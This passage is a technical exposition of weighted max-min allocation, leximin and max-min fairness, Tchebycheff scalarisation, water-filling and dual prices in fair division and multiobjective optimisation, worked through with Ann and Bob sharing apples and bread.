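In other cases, only some of the weights lead to the same point. If bread is worthless to Ann but Bob still values the apples at 3 and the bread at 7, the frontier is the line segment from (0, 10) to (6, 7). Each value of Ann's share of the total weight below 6/13 leads to a different point on the segment. For any share of 6/13 or more, the Pareto-optimal solution is (6, 7).

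Jumps in utility can break the frontier into separate pieces. Suppose Ann represents a community group that gets a utility of 0 from less than half of a hall, 1 from at least half but not all of it, and 2 from the whole hall. Bob's utility is his share of the hall. With Ann's utility listed first, the frontier consists of the points (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (2, 0). Every positive weight vector leads to (1, 0.5), the only point where both have positive utility. Reaching either of the other two requires a zero weight.

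Convexity prevents such breaks even when players cannot transfer utility to one another. Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, proves that the efficient points of a closed convex set form a contractible set, meaning one that can be shrunk continuously to a single point within itself. Such a set cannot be in separate pieces or have a hole through it. With divisible goods and continuous, concave utilities, the frontier is therefore in one piece, although it may be much smaller than the simplex of weights.

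### The same theorem in optimisation

Engineers and doctors often have to balance several objectives at once. Radiation treatment for cancer, for example, should give a high dose to the tumour but a low dose to the healthy tissue around it. Turning such a problem into one with a single objective is called scalarisation. The counterpart of the weighted max-min rule is weighted Tchebycheff scalarisation, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. The Chebyshev distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate.

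Objectives in this field are usually costs, so lower values are better. The method picks a reference point s that is better in every objective than anything achievable. With positive multipliers λᵢ, it then solves

minimise, over all options, the maximum over i of λᵢ (yᵢ − sᵢ),

where yᵢ is the option's value on objective i. The ray in this case starts outside the achievable set, at a point that is too good to be true, and moves towards the set until it touches it. The multipliers are one divided by the components of the ray's direction.

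For Ann and Bob, a suitable reference point is (11, 11), and the method minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from it. The shortfalls at (10, 0) are 1 and 11, so multipliers of 1 and 1/11 select that point. Every shortfall is positive, so even the ends of the frontier have positive multipliers, and the method requires no convention for zero weights.

*Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization* (Helfrich, Perini and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's use for two objectives to Geoffrion in 1967. Bowman, in 1976, and Wierzbicki were among those who proposed it for finding Pareto-optimal outcomes more generally, including with nonlinear objectives. Steuer and Choo proved in 1983 that suitable multipliers reach every Pareto-optimal outcome. They also proposed two ways to avoid outcomes that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

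Helfrich and colleagues extend the reachability result to weakly Pareto-optimal outcomes. They measure costs from the reference point and set each multiplier to one divided by the cost, so every product equals 1. The rest of the proof is the same as above, with the inequalities reversed. Tan and colleagues proved a version of the result again in 2025 for their own preference relations. Such repetition seems common in the field. Bachtler complains of often proving a basic property and then hearing that everyone already knew it, though the paper to cite contains only something similar.

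*Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) describes a perfect scalarisation as one where every solution is Pareto-optimal and every Pareto-optimal point is a solution for some choice of parameters. The weighted Tchebycheff method has the second property but not the first. A unique solution is always Pareto-optimal, but uniqueness is hard to check by computer.

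One of Steuer and Choo's repairs adds a small multiple of the sum of all the objectives, so that waste always makes the score worse. Neussel and Stein report that this augmented method reaches exactly the properly efficient points, where there is a limit to how much one objective can gain per unit lost on another. Most points on most frontiers qualify, but some endpoints do not. Suppose two people share one good and each has a utility equal to the square root of their share. At (1, 0), moving one ten-thousandth of the good to the second person lowers the first person's utility by 0.00005 and raises the second's by 0.01, which is 200 times as much. Moving a millionth gives a ratio of 2,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks, so the augmented method misses this point, although the plain method reaches it.

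Neussel and Stein study another alternative, which replaces the maximum with a sum of powers. It raises each distance from the reference point to a power p, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds up the results. With p = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as p grows it behaves more and more like the maximum. In the machine example, an equal split leaves each user a shortfall of 0.75 from (1, 1), while giving one person the whole hour leaves shortfalls of 0 and 1. With equal coefficients, giving one person the whole hour scores 1 for any p. The equal split scores 1.125 with p = 2, which is worse, and about 0.84 with p = 3, which is better.

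The sum of powers can be easier to solve than the floor version of a max-min problem. The floor version turns the objectives into constraints, which can be difficult for a solver if the objectives are not well behaved, while the sum of powers leaves the constraints unchanged. The user does have to choose p, and Neussel and Stein give a formula for a sufficient value, based on the steepest trade-off the user is willing to consider and the error they will accept.

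### Sampling a frontier

A decision-maker can fix the weights in advance and accept the result, adjust them step by step after seeing each outcome, or choose from a computed spread of points on the frontier. A complete list of these points is seldom practical. Tan and colleagues cite a test case from power engineering with more than 1.03 million weakly Pareto-optimal outcomes.

*A New Scalarization and Numerical Method for Constructing Weak Pareto Front* (Dutta and Kaya, 2011) describes a simple procedure for two objectives. The procedure first optimises each objective on its own to find the two ends of the frontier. It then chooses a reference point, divides the angle between the rays from that point to the two ends into equal steps, and solves one Tchebycheff problem for each ray.

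Evenly spaced rays or weights need not give evenly spaced points on the Pareto frontier. The table shows five evenly spaced weight vectors for Ann and Bob. In the last column, Ann reports all her values multiplied by ten, but her utilities are shown in the original units for comparison.

| Weights (Ann, Bob) | Utilities with the original values | Utilities when Ann's values are ten times as large |
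|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| (0.25, 0.75) | (2.86, 8.57) | (0.33, 9.84) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (6.36, 6.36) | (0.95, 9.52) |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (8.40, 2.80) | (2.61, 8.70) |
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

With the original values, the distances between neighbouring points range from 3.2 to 4.1. The weight vectors correspond to evenly spaced points on the straight segment from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and rays from the origin project these points onto the frontier. The projection stretches the gaps where the frontier is further from the origin or where the ray meets it at a slant. Multiplying Ann's values by ten makes the spacing much less even. Four of the five points then lie close together at Bob's end, and the last gap is 11.4.

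Putting the objectives on a common scale before choosing the weights remedies the crowding. Neussel and Stein describe a standard transformation, which subtracts the reference value from each objective and divides by the distance between the reference value and the objective's worst value. For players, the convention that everyone assigns the same value to the whole stock has the same effect.

The remaining unevenness shrinks if the rays start further away, since rays from a distant point are almost parallel near the frontier. Dutta and Kaya therefore recommend a reference point well beyond the best achievable values. They compare their method with Das and Dennis's normal boundary intersection, which uses exactly parallel lines that start on the segment between the frontier's two ends and run at right angles to it. For Ann and Bob, this gives (3.33, 8.33), (6.36, 6.36) and (8.18, 3.18) between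 the two ends, and the gaps are all between 3.6 and 3.8.

Ties also distort a sample. When several outcomes solve the same Tchebycheff problem, the solver may return one that is not on the chosen ray, and points from different rays can cluster together. Dutta and Kaya solve this by adding the ray as a constraint, which forces all the weighted distances to be equal. This works well for their aim of mapping weakly Pareto-optimal outcomes too, provided that the frontier has no gaps. If a ray passes through a gap, the result can be a poor outcome, so the procedure ends by removing every candidate that another one beats on both objectives. On a coarse grid, some poor outcomes may survive.

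Requiring every player to have the same ratio of utility to weight can waste goods. For example, if Ann wants only apples and Bob wants only bread, this rule with weights (2, 1) gives them utilities (10, 5) and leaves half of the bread unused.

The number of weight vectors in a grid rises quickly with the number of players. Steps of one tenth give 11 weight vectors for two players, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, and each one requires solving a separate problem. It is often better to choose new weights where the sample is thinnest. With two players, every frontier point between two neighbouring samples lies in the rectangle with those samples as opposite corners, since a frontier point that is better for Ann than one sample must be worse for Bob. The largest rectangle is where the most could be missing.

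In the last column of the table, this is the rectangle between (2.61, 8.70) and (10, 0). It contains (6, 7), the only Pareto-optimal allocation that divides neither good and gives each player something. Aiming the next ray at the centre of the rectangle yields (7.17, 4.95), and one can then repeat the step with the largest remaining rectangle.

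## Ties and the lexicographic version of the rule

When Ann wants only apples and Bob wants only bread, the weighted max-min rule can leave goods unused. With weights (1, 2), it gives Bob all the bread, for a utility of 10, but allows Ann any utility from 5 to 10. Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2005), in *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem*, call such ties a serious flaw because large practical problems usually have them.

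### Leximin

Leximin, short for lexicographic max-min, ranks allocations by their ratios uᵢ/wᵢ, sorted from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest ratios first, then the second smallest if those are equal, and so on. Repeated ratios stay in the list, so (1, 4, 7, 1), an example from *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024), becomes (1, 1, 4, 7). An allocation is leximin-optimal if no other allocation ranks higher.

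With weights (1, 2), utilities of (5, 10) give the sorted utility-to-weight ratios (5, 5), and utilities of (10, 10) give (5, 10). The first entries tie, and the second entry is larger in (5, 10), so leximin selects the utilities (10, 10).

A leximin-optimal allocation is always Pareto-optimal. If another allocation raised one player's utility and lowered nobody's, no entry in the sorted list would fall and at least one would rise, so it would rank higher. Leximin can also select every Pareto-optimal point u* that the plain rule can. Setting w = u* makes u* the only max-min solution, and leximin chooses among the max-min solutions, so it selects u*.

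Every compact achievable set has a leximin optimum. Ogryczak and his co-authors prove that a convex set has only one leximin-optimal utility vector. Suppose there were two, and consider the players whose ratios differ between them. Let r be the lowest ratio that any of these players has in either vector. At the midpoint of the two vectors, all of these players have ratios above r, and the other players' ratios are unchanged. The midpoint therefore has the same ratios below r as the vector in which one of these players was at r, but fewer ratios equal to r. It ranks higher than that vector, which contradicts the assumption that both were optimal.

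No single real-valued score can rank allocations exactly as leximin does. For any real number a, leximin ranks two players' ratios of a and a + 2 above ratios of a and a + 1, so there must be a gap between the two scores. Every pair with a lower minimum must score below this gap and every pair with a higher minimum above it, so the gaps for different values of a cannot overlap. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

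Multiplying the sorted ratios by decreasing numbers and adding up the results comes close if the numbers fall steeply enough. Ogryczak, Hurkała and Śliwiński, in *Importance weighted max-min fairness and related compensatory models for network resource allocation*, give an example with three connections that have equal weights and rates limited by y₁ + y₃ ≤ 2 and y₂ + y₃ ≤ 3. Multipliers of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, starting from the smallest rate, select (2, 3, 0), which leaves the third connection with nothing. Multipliers of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 select (1, 2, 1), the leximin optimum. (Their "importance weights" are something else again: a player with three times the importance counts as three players.)

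### Max-min fairness

Network engineers use a closely related standard, called max-min fairness, to share capacity between connections. An allocation is max-min fair when nobody can gain except at the expense of someone whose ratio is no higher. *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006) defines an achievable vector x as max-min fair if, whenever another achievable vector gives some player s more than x does, it gives less to some player t with xₜ/wₜ ≤ xₛ/wₛ.

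Many authors, including Ogryczak and his colleagues, use "max-min fair" to mean leximin-optimal. The two often coincide, but leximin compares two sorted lists regardless of which player holds which place, while max-min fairness considers each gain and the player who loses by it.

If a max-min fair vector x exists, it is the unique leximin optimum. Any other feasible vector y must give some players less than x does, since otherwise someone would gain at nobody's expense. Among these losers, take the one with the lowest ratio in x, and call that ratio r. Players with ratios below r in x have not lost anything, and they cannot have gained, because a gain would require a loser at or below their own ratio. So y keeps all of x's ratios below r and adds at least one more, the loser's new ratio, which ranks y below x.

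A leximin-optimal allocation need not be max-min fair. Pióro (2010), in *On the notion of max-min fairness and its applications to routing optimization*, describes two connections between the same two points, with one path of capacity 1 and another of capacity 2. If each connection must use a single path, the leximin-optimal allocations are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and neither is max-min fair. For example, (1, 2) fails because moving to (2, 1) gives the first connection more and takes only from the second, which had the larger share. If the connections can split their traffic, both get 1.5, which is max-min fair.

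A set can have a unique leximin optimum and still have no max-min fair vector. Radunović and Le Boudec give an example whose best points are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Leximin selects (3, 1) because its values in increasing order, (1, 3), rank above (1, 2). But (3, 1) is not max-min fair, since the second player can go from 1 to 2 at the expense of the first, who had 3. Their other example, with best points (1, 3) and (3, 1), has the same shape as the set that Pióro's two paths produce. They call both examples artificial and say they know of no real network with such sets.

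Radunović and Le Boudec prove that every compact convex set has a max-min fair vector, whatever the weights. They take a leximin optimum x and suppose that some vector y in the set raises player s without lowering anyone at or below s's level. Moving a small part of the way from x to y then raises s, lowers nobody at or below that level, and keeps everyone else above it. The resulting vector ranks higher than x, which is impossible because x is a leximin optimum.

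The theorem also covers some utilities that are not concave. It is enough that the set of rates is compact and convex and that each player's utility is a continuous, increasing function of that player's own rate. The example of two people who share an hour of machine time, with utilities equal to the squares of their shares, meets these conditions, so a max-min fair vector exists even though their achievable set is not convex.

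### Max-min programming

Radunović and Le Boudec's general method, max-min programming, settles the ratios from the bottom up:

1. Find the largest t for which some allocation gives every player a ratio of at least t.
2. Find the players whose ratio cannot exceed t in any such allocation, and fix them at t.
3. Repeat for the remaining players, without lowering anyone already fixed, until nobody is left.

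Every round fixes at least one player if a max-min fair vector exists, so n players need at most n rounds. With linear constraints, each round is a linear program, and Radunović and Le Boudec estimate that the whole procedure takes about one program per player.

That figure doesn't include the work of finding the stuck players. Balan, Richards and Luke (2008), in *Algorithms for Leximin-Optimal Fair Policies in Repeated Games*, complain that the method gives no practical guidance on this step. Ogryczak and colleagues test each player who ended the round at t by maximising that player's ratio while the others keep their floors. If the ratio stays at t, the player is stuck. In bad cases this takes about n²/2 programs, or 200 for 20 players.

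A faster way uses the dual variables that linear-programming software already computes. Each player's floor has one, which measures how quickly the best t would fall if that floor went up. A positive value proves that the player is stuck in every solution. The values add up to 1, so at least one is positive. Each round therefore fixes at least one player, and n programs are enough. If some stuck players have a value of zero, the next round may find the same t again, and it then fixes at least one of them.

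People keep rediscovering these methods. Balan and his co-authors abandoned their paper as a conference submission when they learned that others had already published the algorithms. Pióro remarks that engineers frequently reinvent max-min fairness, often wrongly.

The tests also depend on convexity, which ensures that if one allocation lifts Ann above t and another lifts Bob, the average of the two lifts both. With Pióro's two unsplittable connections, the first round gives t = 1, and the tests show that each connection can rise above 1, but they cannot rise together. The procedure therefore has no connection to fix and cannot continue. Radunović and Le Boudec note that on their own counterexamples max-min programming ends at (1, 1), which is not Pareto-optimal.

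Leximin on a set that is not convex needs a different formulation. One option is to maximise the smallest ratio, then the sum of the two smallest, then the sum of the three smallest, and so on, which ranks allocations exactly as the sorted lists do. For ratios y₁, …, yₙ, the sum of the k smallest equals

the maximum over r of k × r − Σⱼ max(r − yⱼ, 0).

For (1, 4, 7, 1) and k = 3, the best r is 4, which gives 12 − 3 − 3 = 6, the sum of 1, 1 and 4. A solver can handle this formula with linear constraints alone. For single-path routing on an 11-node network, Pióro reports that the method took 107 seconds, while an older formulation that picks out each sorted entry with binary variables took 1,920 seconds.

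The formulation becomes large for many players because it adds about n² variables and n² constraints, or a million of each for a thousand players. *Efficient Approximation Methods for Lexicographic Max-Min Optimization* (Śliwiński, 2024) proposes two approximations that reduce the size of the problem.

### Water-filling

Pióro explains the simplest method with a litre of beer and three customers. The barman pours equally for all of them until one is full, then divides the rest equally between the other two. If that customer is full at 25 centilitres, the others get 37.5 each.

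The lexicographic rule works by water-filling. All the ratios of utility to weight rise from zero at the same speed, so the utilities grow in proportion to the weights. When some players reach a limit, their utilities stay fixed while the others' keep rising. The first stage moves along the ray from the origin, and the later stages use goods that would otherwise be left unused.

Water-filling works when players may discard what they have, a property economists call free disposal. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that each round then gives the same result as a round of max-min programming. Because players can discard any surplus above t, each round only has to search along a line.

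Their example has two connections with rates x₁ and x₂ and three limits:

x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 8.

With equal weights, both rates rise to 3, where the second connection reaches its limit. The first continues until the total is 8 and ends at 5. With weights (2, 1), the rates after time t are 2t and t. The total reaches 8 at t = 8/3, and both connections stop there, before either reaches its limit.

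| Weights | First limit reached | Solutions of the plain rule | Result of water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 3, x₁ from 3 to 5 | (5, 3) |
| (2, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 8 | (16/3, 8/3) only | (16/3, 8/3) |
| (8, 1) | x₁ = 7 | x₁ = 7, x₂ from 7/8 to 1 | (7, 1) |

The Pareto frontier is the segment from (5, 3) to (7, 1). If w₁/w₂ is at most 5/3, the second connection reaches 3 by the time the total reaches 8, and the result is (5, 3). If w₁/w₂ is at least 7, the result is (7, 1). The outcome moves along the frontier only when the ratio is between these two values. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, changing the first connection's weight changes the outcome only between 5/8 and 7/8, a quarter of the weight's possible range.

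Each round only requires calculating the t at which each inequality would stop the rise and taking the smallest. This is much less work than solving a linear program, but the inequalities have to be stated in terms of the utilities. Ann and Bob's frontier in the original example needed only two inequalities. With many goods and players, it can be hard to derive the list from the supply limits, and max-min programming works without it.

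Without free disposal, water-filling can fail. Suppose two servers must together send a client at least 7 units of data, subject to the same three limits, and each wants to send as little as possible. The fairest outcome, (4, 3), minimises the heavier load. Water-filling requires equal loads, which would have to be at least 3.5 each, more than the second server can carry. Max-min programming, with the signs reversed, finds (4, 3) in one round.

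### Adding a small sum

A quicker repair adds a tie-breaker to the objective:

maximise minᵢ uᵢ/wᵢ + ρ Σᵢ uᵢ/wᵢ,

where ρ is a small positive number. This is the augmented Tchebycheff form that Steuer and Choo proposed in *An interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure for multiple objective programming* (1983), written for utilities. Their other repair works in two stages, with the sum as a second objective. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) sets ρ to 0.001 and describes the extra term as mainly a tie-breaker. In the example with apples and bread, any such term is enough to give Ann the rest of her apples, and it takes one optimisation instead of a sequence.

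But the sum doesn't depend on how the remaining utility is distributed. Suppose all three players have equal weights. Ann wants only the apples, which are worth 2 to her in total. Bob and Carol want only the bread, and all of it is worth 10 to Bob and 8 to Carol. The smallest utility can't exceed 2, because Ann can get no more. Once Carol also has 2, the sum is largest if Bob gets the rest of the bread, so Ann, Bob and Carol end up with 2, 7.5 and 2. Leximin gives Bob and Carol 40/9 (about 4.44) each. Ogryczak and colleagues call the augmented form a very rough approximation to leximin, because it depends only on the worst outcome and the average.

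Ann gets 2 in both of these allocations, but her presence also changes the choice between them. Without her, the smallest utilities in the two allocations would be 2 and 4.44, and the augmented form with a small ρ would select the equal outcome. Ogryczak and colleagues report that leximin is the only refinement of the max-min rule in which a player who is indifferent between two outcomes never affects the choice between them.

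The added term can also lower the minimum. If two players have equal ratios and a move along the frontier lowers one ratio by 1 and raises the other by s, the objective changes by −1 + ρ(s − 1), which is a gain if s is greater than 1 + 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.001, the augmented form lowers one player's ratio only when the other's rises by more than 1,001 times as much. A variant puts the small sum inside the maximum, and *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (2019) proves that it too reaches exactly the properly efficient points.

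Very unequal weights can produce a trade-off of 1,001 to 1. Suppose two people with weights (1000, 1) share one good, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their share. The plain rule gives the second person about a millionth of the good. With ρ = 0.001, the augmented form gives that person almost half, because their utility is divided by a much smaller weight and so dominates the sum of ratios. Reducing ρ to a millionth restores the plain rule's answer here.

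## Weighted sums, prices and a way to compute the allocation

The weighted max-min rule is one of two classic ways to sweep out the Pareto frontier. The other is the weighted sum rule, which gives each player i a coefficient αᵢ, zero or more, and chooses the allocation that maximises

α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ.

Only the proportions between the coefficients matter, as with weights, and a larger coefficient favours its player. When the achievable set is convex, every weighted max-min problem has a matching set of coefficients for the weighted sum. With linear utilities, these coefficients also determine prices for the goods.

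### One good at a time

With linear utilities, the weighted sum rule can be computed one good at a time, without a solver. Let vᵢⱼ be player i's value for the whole of good j. Giving good j to player i adds αᵢvᵢⱼ to the sum, however the other goods are allocated, so each good should go to the player with the highest αᵢvᵢⱼ. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca trace this back to Dubins and Spanier, who used the same comparison to assign each point of a cake.

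In the running example, Ann values the apples at 6 and the bread at 4, and Bob values them at 3 and 7. Ann gets the apples if 6α_Ann is greater than 3α_Bob, and the bread if 4α_Ann is greater than 7α_Bob.

| α_Ann / α_Bob | Apples | Bread | Utilities (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | Bob | Bob | (0, 10) |
| exactly 1/2 | any split | Bob | anything from (0, 10) to (6, 7) |
| between 1/2 and 7/4 | Ann | Bob | (6, 7) |
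| exactly 7/4 | Ann | any split | anything from (6, 7) to (10, 0) |
| above 7/4 | Ann | Ann | (10, 0) |

The sum rule therefore singles out only the three corners of the frontier. It can reach (3, 8.5) only when the ratio is exactly 1/2, and then every point on the flatter segment has the same weighted sum. Max-min weights of (3, 8.5) lead to that point and no other. Raising the ratio from 1.74 to 1.76 moves the sum rule's outcome from (6, 7) to (10, 0), whereas a small change in max-min weights moves the max-min outcome only slightly.

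The difference comes from the flat pieces of the frontier. If two people share one good and each person's utility is the square root of their share, the frontier is a quarter circle and the sum rule has no ties. The two rules agree on this frontier, where weights of (3, 4) and sum coefficients of (3, 4) both give utilities of (0.6, 0.8).

With linear utilities, every Pareto-optimal allocation has the largest weighted sum, possibly tied, under some set of positive coefficients. Gölz and Yaghoubizade (2025) prove this in *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* and credit the result to Hal Varian. They consider all the coefficient vectors under which a given point has the largest sum. If none of these vectors is positive in every entry, a separation theorem gives a direction that raises someone's utility, lowers nobody's and violates none of the constraints that bind at that point. The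 achievable set has flat faces, so a small enough step in this direction stays inside it, which means the point is not Pareto-optimal.

The last step depends on the flat faces. On the quarter circle, the point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but it has the largest weighted sum only if the second person's coefficient is zero. When the achievable set is not convex, as for the two people who share an hour of machine time, some Pareto-optimal points do not have the largest weighted sum for any coefficients.

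### The best t as a minimum

Write g(α) for the largest weighted sum that any allocation achieves with coefficients α. Scale the coefficients so that α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ = 1. If the achievable set is convex and compact, and players can discard what they do not want, then

best t = the minimum of g(α) over all such α.

Half of this is easy to prove. At a weighted max-min solution, every player i has at least wᵢt, so the weighted sum is at least t(α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ) = t. The largest achievable sum, g(α), is therefore also at least t. So every choice of coefficients gives an upper bound on the best t, even if the achievable set is not convex.

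The other half needs the achievable set to be convex. No achievable vector is greater than t × w in every entry, since such a vector would have a smallest ratio above t. The achievable set and the set of vectors greater than t × w in every entry are therefore disjoint convex sets, so some flat surface separates them, and its slope gives the coefficients. None of the coefficients is negative, because the second set contains vectors with arbitrarily large entries. After scaling, no achievable vector has a weighted sum above t, so g(α) equals t for these coefficients.

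For Ann and Bob with equal weights, the coefficients are (a, 1 − a). Adding up the higher product for each good gives g:

| Ann's coefficient a | Product for the apples | Product for the bread | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 14/3 | 6.67 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 7/11 | 42/11 | 28/11 | 70/11 ≈ 6.36 |
| 3/4 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The function falls until a = 7/11 and rises after it. The minimum, 70/11, is the best t that the linear program found.

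On a graph, the coefficients set the slope of a line, and g(α) measures how far out the line can move before it leaves the achievable set. At that limit, the line crosses the ray from the origin at t = g(α). This value overestimates the best t unless the line touches the set at the point where the ray leaves it. Ann and Bob's frontier has only two slopes, so the smaller of the two limits on t in the earlier formula was always the exact answer.

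The correspondence between weights and coefficients is lopsided:

| w_Ann / w_Bob | Matching α_Ann / α_Bob | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| below 6/7 | 1/2 | a point on the flatter segment |
| exactly 6/7 | anything from 1/2 to 7/4 | (6, 7) |
| above 6/7 | 7/4 | a point on the steeper segment |

Along a segment, changing the weights changes the outcome but not the coefficients, so finding the best coefficients does not always identify the allocation. With equal weights, the coefficients are 7/11 and 4/11, and every point on the steeper segment gives the same weighted sum. Setting the two utilities equal then gives the point (70/11, 70/11). At the corner, the coefficients can vary without any change in the weights or the outcome.

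The coefficients also make it quick to check a proposed solution. Given an allocation with a smallest ratio of 70/11 and the coefficients 7/11 and 4/11, a reader can confirm that g is also 70/11 and conclude that no allocation does better.

Without convexity, the minimum of g can be above the best t. For the two people sharing the machine, the best t with equal weights is 0.25, but g(α) equals the larger coefficient, which is at least 0.5.

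### Prices and budgets

The linear program for the max-min problem has a companion program, its dual, with one variable for each constraint. The variables for the players' floors are the coefficients αᵢ. Multiplied by the weights, they are the dual values that revealed which players were stuck in the leximin procedure. Each good also has a variable pⱼ, and the dual program is

minimise p₁ + … + pₘ, subject to

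pⱼ ≥ αᵢvᵢⱼ for every player i and good j, and

α₁w₁ + … + αₙwₙ = 1, with no variable negative.

For given coefficients, the lowest possible pⱼ is the highest αᵢvᵢⱼ, so these minimums sum to g(α). With equal weights, pⱼ is 42/11 for the apples and 28/11 for the bread. These values measure scarcity. Increasing the bread slightly, to 1 + ε units, would raise the best t by 28ε/11, and the same increase in apples would raise it by 42ε/11.

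They also work as prices. Each player receives only goods whose price equals αᵢvᵢⱼ, so every good that player i holds provides 1/αᵢ units of utility per unit of money, and no other good provides more. Ann gets 11/7 units of utility per unit of money from either apples or bread. Bob gets 11/4 from bread and only 11/14 from apples. If each had just enough money to pay for their own bundle, neither could buy anything better.

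Player i's bundle costs αᵢuᵢ, because the price of each good in it is αᵢ times the good's value to player i. Ann needs a budget of 7/11 × 70/11 ≈ 4.05 and Bob needs 4/11 × 70/11 ≈ 2.31. With equal weights, Ann therefore has 7/11 of the money. In general, player i's share of the money is αᵢwᵢ.

Equal budgets can give a different allocation from equal weights. If Ann and Bob have one unit of money each and both goods cost one unit, Ann buys the apples and Bob buys the bread. Their utilities are 6 and 7, which is the max-min solution for weights (6, 7). Andelman and colleagues give a more extreme example with a single good, worth 1 to one player and 99 to the other. Equal budgets split it in half, for utilities of 0.5 and 49.5. The max-min allocation with equal weights gives 99 per cent of the good to the first player. If the whole good costs one token, the players need budgets of 0.99 and 0.01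 tokens to buy these shares.

This type of market, where people spend fixed budgets of money that has no other use, is called a Fisher market, after the economist Irving Fisher. Andelman and colleagues prove that suitable prices and budgets support any Pareto-optimal allocation when utilities are linear and every player puts a positive value on every good. They first remove loops of shared goods, then pick any player and price that player's goods in proportion to the player's values. Starting with Ann gives apples a price of 6 and bread a price of 4, the same proportion as 42/11 to 28/11. Each player who shares a good that already has a price must get the same value per unit of money from their other goods, which fixes more prices. Each player's budget is the cost of their bundle.

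When no shared good connects two groups of players, the method has to set the price level of one group relative to the other. At (6, 7), Ann holds only apples and Bob holds only bread. Ann prefers apples as long as they cost at most 3/2 times as much as bread, and Bob prefers bread as long as apples cost at least 3/7 times as much, so any price ratio from 3/7 to 3/2 works. Andelman and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable price levels always exist, and a linear program to compute them.

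The same result follows more quickly from the sum coefficients. A Pareto-optimal allocation maximises the weighted sum for some positive coefficients, so pricing each good at its highest αᵢvᵢⱼ makes every player content with their bundle. In their 1954 paper on market equilibrium, Arrow and Debreu already treated it as known that a competitive equilibrium can realise every Pareto-optimal allocation, although Andelman and colleagues believe they are the first to give an equilibrium for arbitrary Pareto-optimal allocations. Andelman and colleagues add an efficient way to compute the prices and budgets.

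Two conditions limit this reading of the dual variables:

- **Positive coefficients.** If bread is worthless to Ann and the weights are equal, the best t is 6 and the matching coefficients are (1, 0). Bread then has a price of zero and Bob has a budget of zero. The prices correctly show that more bread would not raise the smallest utility, but they do not say whether Bob should get the last seventh of it.
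- **Linear utilities.** If utilities are concave, a good's price equals the coefficient times the value of a little more of the good. The first units are worth more than that, so a bundle can cost less than αᵢuᵢ, and the budget has to match its actual cost.

### Negishi's proof that markets have an equilibrium

So far, the allocation has determined the budgets. In an ordinary market, people start with goods of their own, and their incomes depend on the prices of those goods. Chichilnisky and Heal searched over max-min weights to prove that such a market has an equilibrium.

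Negishi (1960) devised the method in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, where he searched over sum coefficients instead. For any coefficients, he finds an allocation that maximises the weighted sum and takes the prices from the dual variables of that maximisation. His model includes firms, and at these prices they maximise their profits and supply meets demand. The only equilibrium condition that can fail is that each person's bundle costs exactly their income.

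The coefficients then need adjusting. Suppose Ann and Bob each own half of the apples and half of the bread, and start with coefficients of (1, 1). Ann gets the apples and Bob gets the bread, at prices of 6 and 7. Each has an income of 6.5, but Ann's bundle costs 6 and Bob's costs 7. Negishi's procedure raises the coefficient of anyone who spends less than their income, relative to those who spend more. At coefficients of (7, 6), both goods cost 42 and both incomes are 42, so this is an equilibrium, with utilities of (6, 7).

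In general, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of coefficients unchanged. With these coefficients, the gaps between income and spending all have the same sign. Since total income equals total spending, the gaps add up to zero, so every gap is zero. Each person's coefficient is then one divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more unit of money. In the max-min example, Ann's 11/7 units of utility per unit of money were likewise one divided by her coefficient.

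Negishi assumes that utilities are continuous, increasing and concave, or that a change of scale makes them concave. Several allocations can have the largest sum for the same coefficients, so he uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a set of results for each input. According to the HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium*, a history of such proofs, Negishi's approach is much used today.

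### Closing in from above and below

A linear program can divide a finite list of homogeneous goods. A cake whose value varies from point to point has infinitely many parts to assign, so the program would need infinitely many unknowns. Dall'Aglio and Di Luca solve this problem by searching for the minimum of g. They first divide each player's values by that player's weight, so their coefficients add up to 1. Their procedure is as follows:

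1. Start with equal coefficients.
2. Give each part of the cake to the player for whom coefficient times value is highest.
3. Use the resulting ratios of utility to weight to compute an upper and a lower bound on the best t, and keep the best bounds found so far.
4. Stop if the bounds are close enough. Otherwise, lower the coefficients of players whose ratios are above the average, raise the others, and return to step 2.

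The upper bound is g(α). The lower bound comes from an allocation that equalises the ratios. Let h be the player with the highest ratio rₕ. Mix the current allocation with small portions of the allocations that give everything to one of the other players, until all the ratios are equal. If cⱼ is the ratio that player j would have with the whole cake, the common ratio is

rₕ / (1 + Σⱼ (rₕ − rⱼ)/cⱼ), where the sum runs over all players except h.

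For Ann and Bob with equal weights, the first round gives utilities of (6, 7) and an upper bound of 6.5. The lower bound is 7 / (1 + 1/10) = 70/11, which is the exact answer. The mixture is 10/11 of the allocation (6, 7) and 1/11 of the allocation that gives Ann everything, so Ann gets all the apples and 1/11 of the bread.

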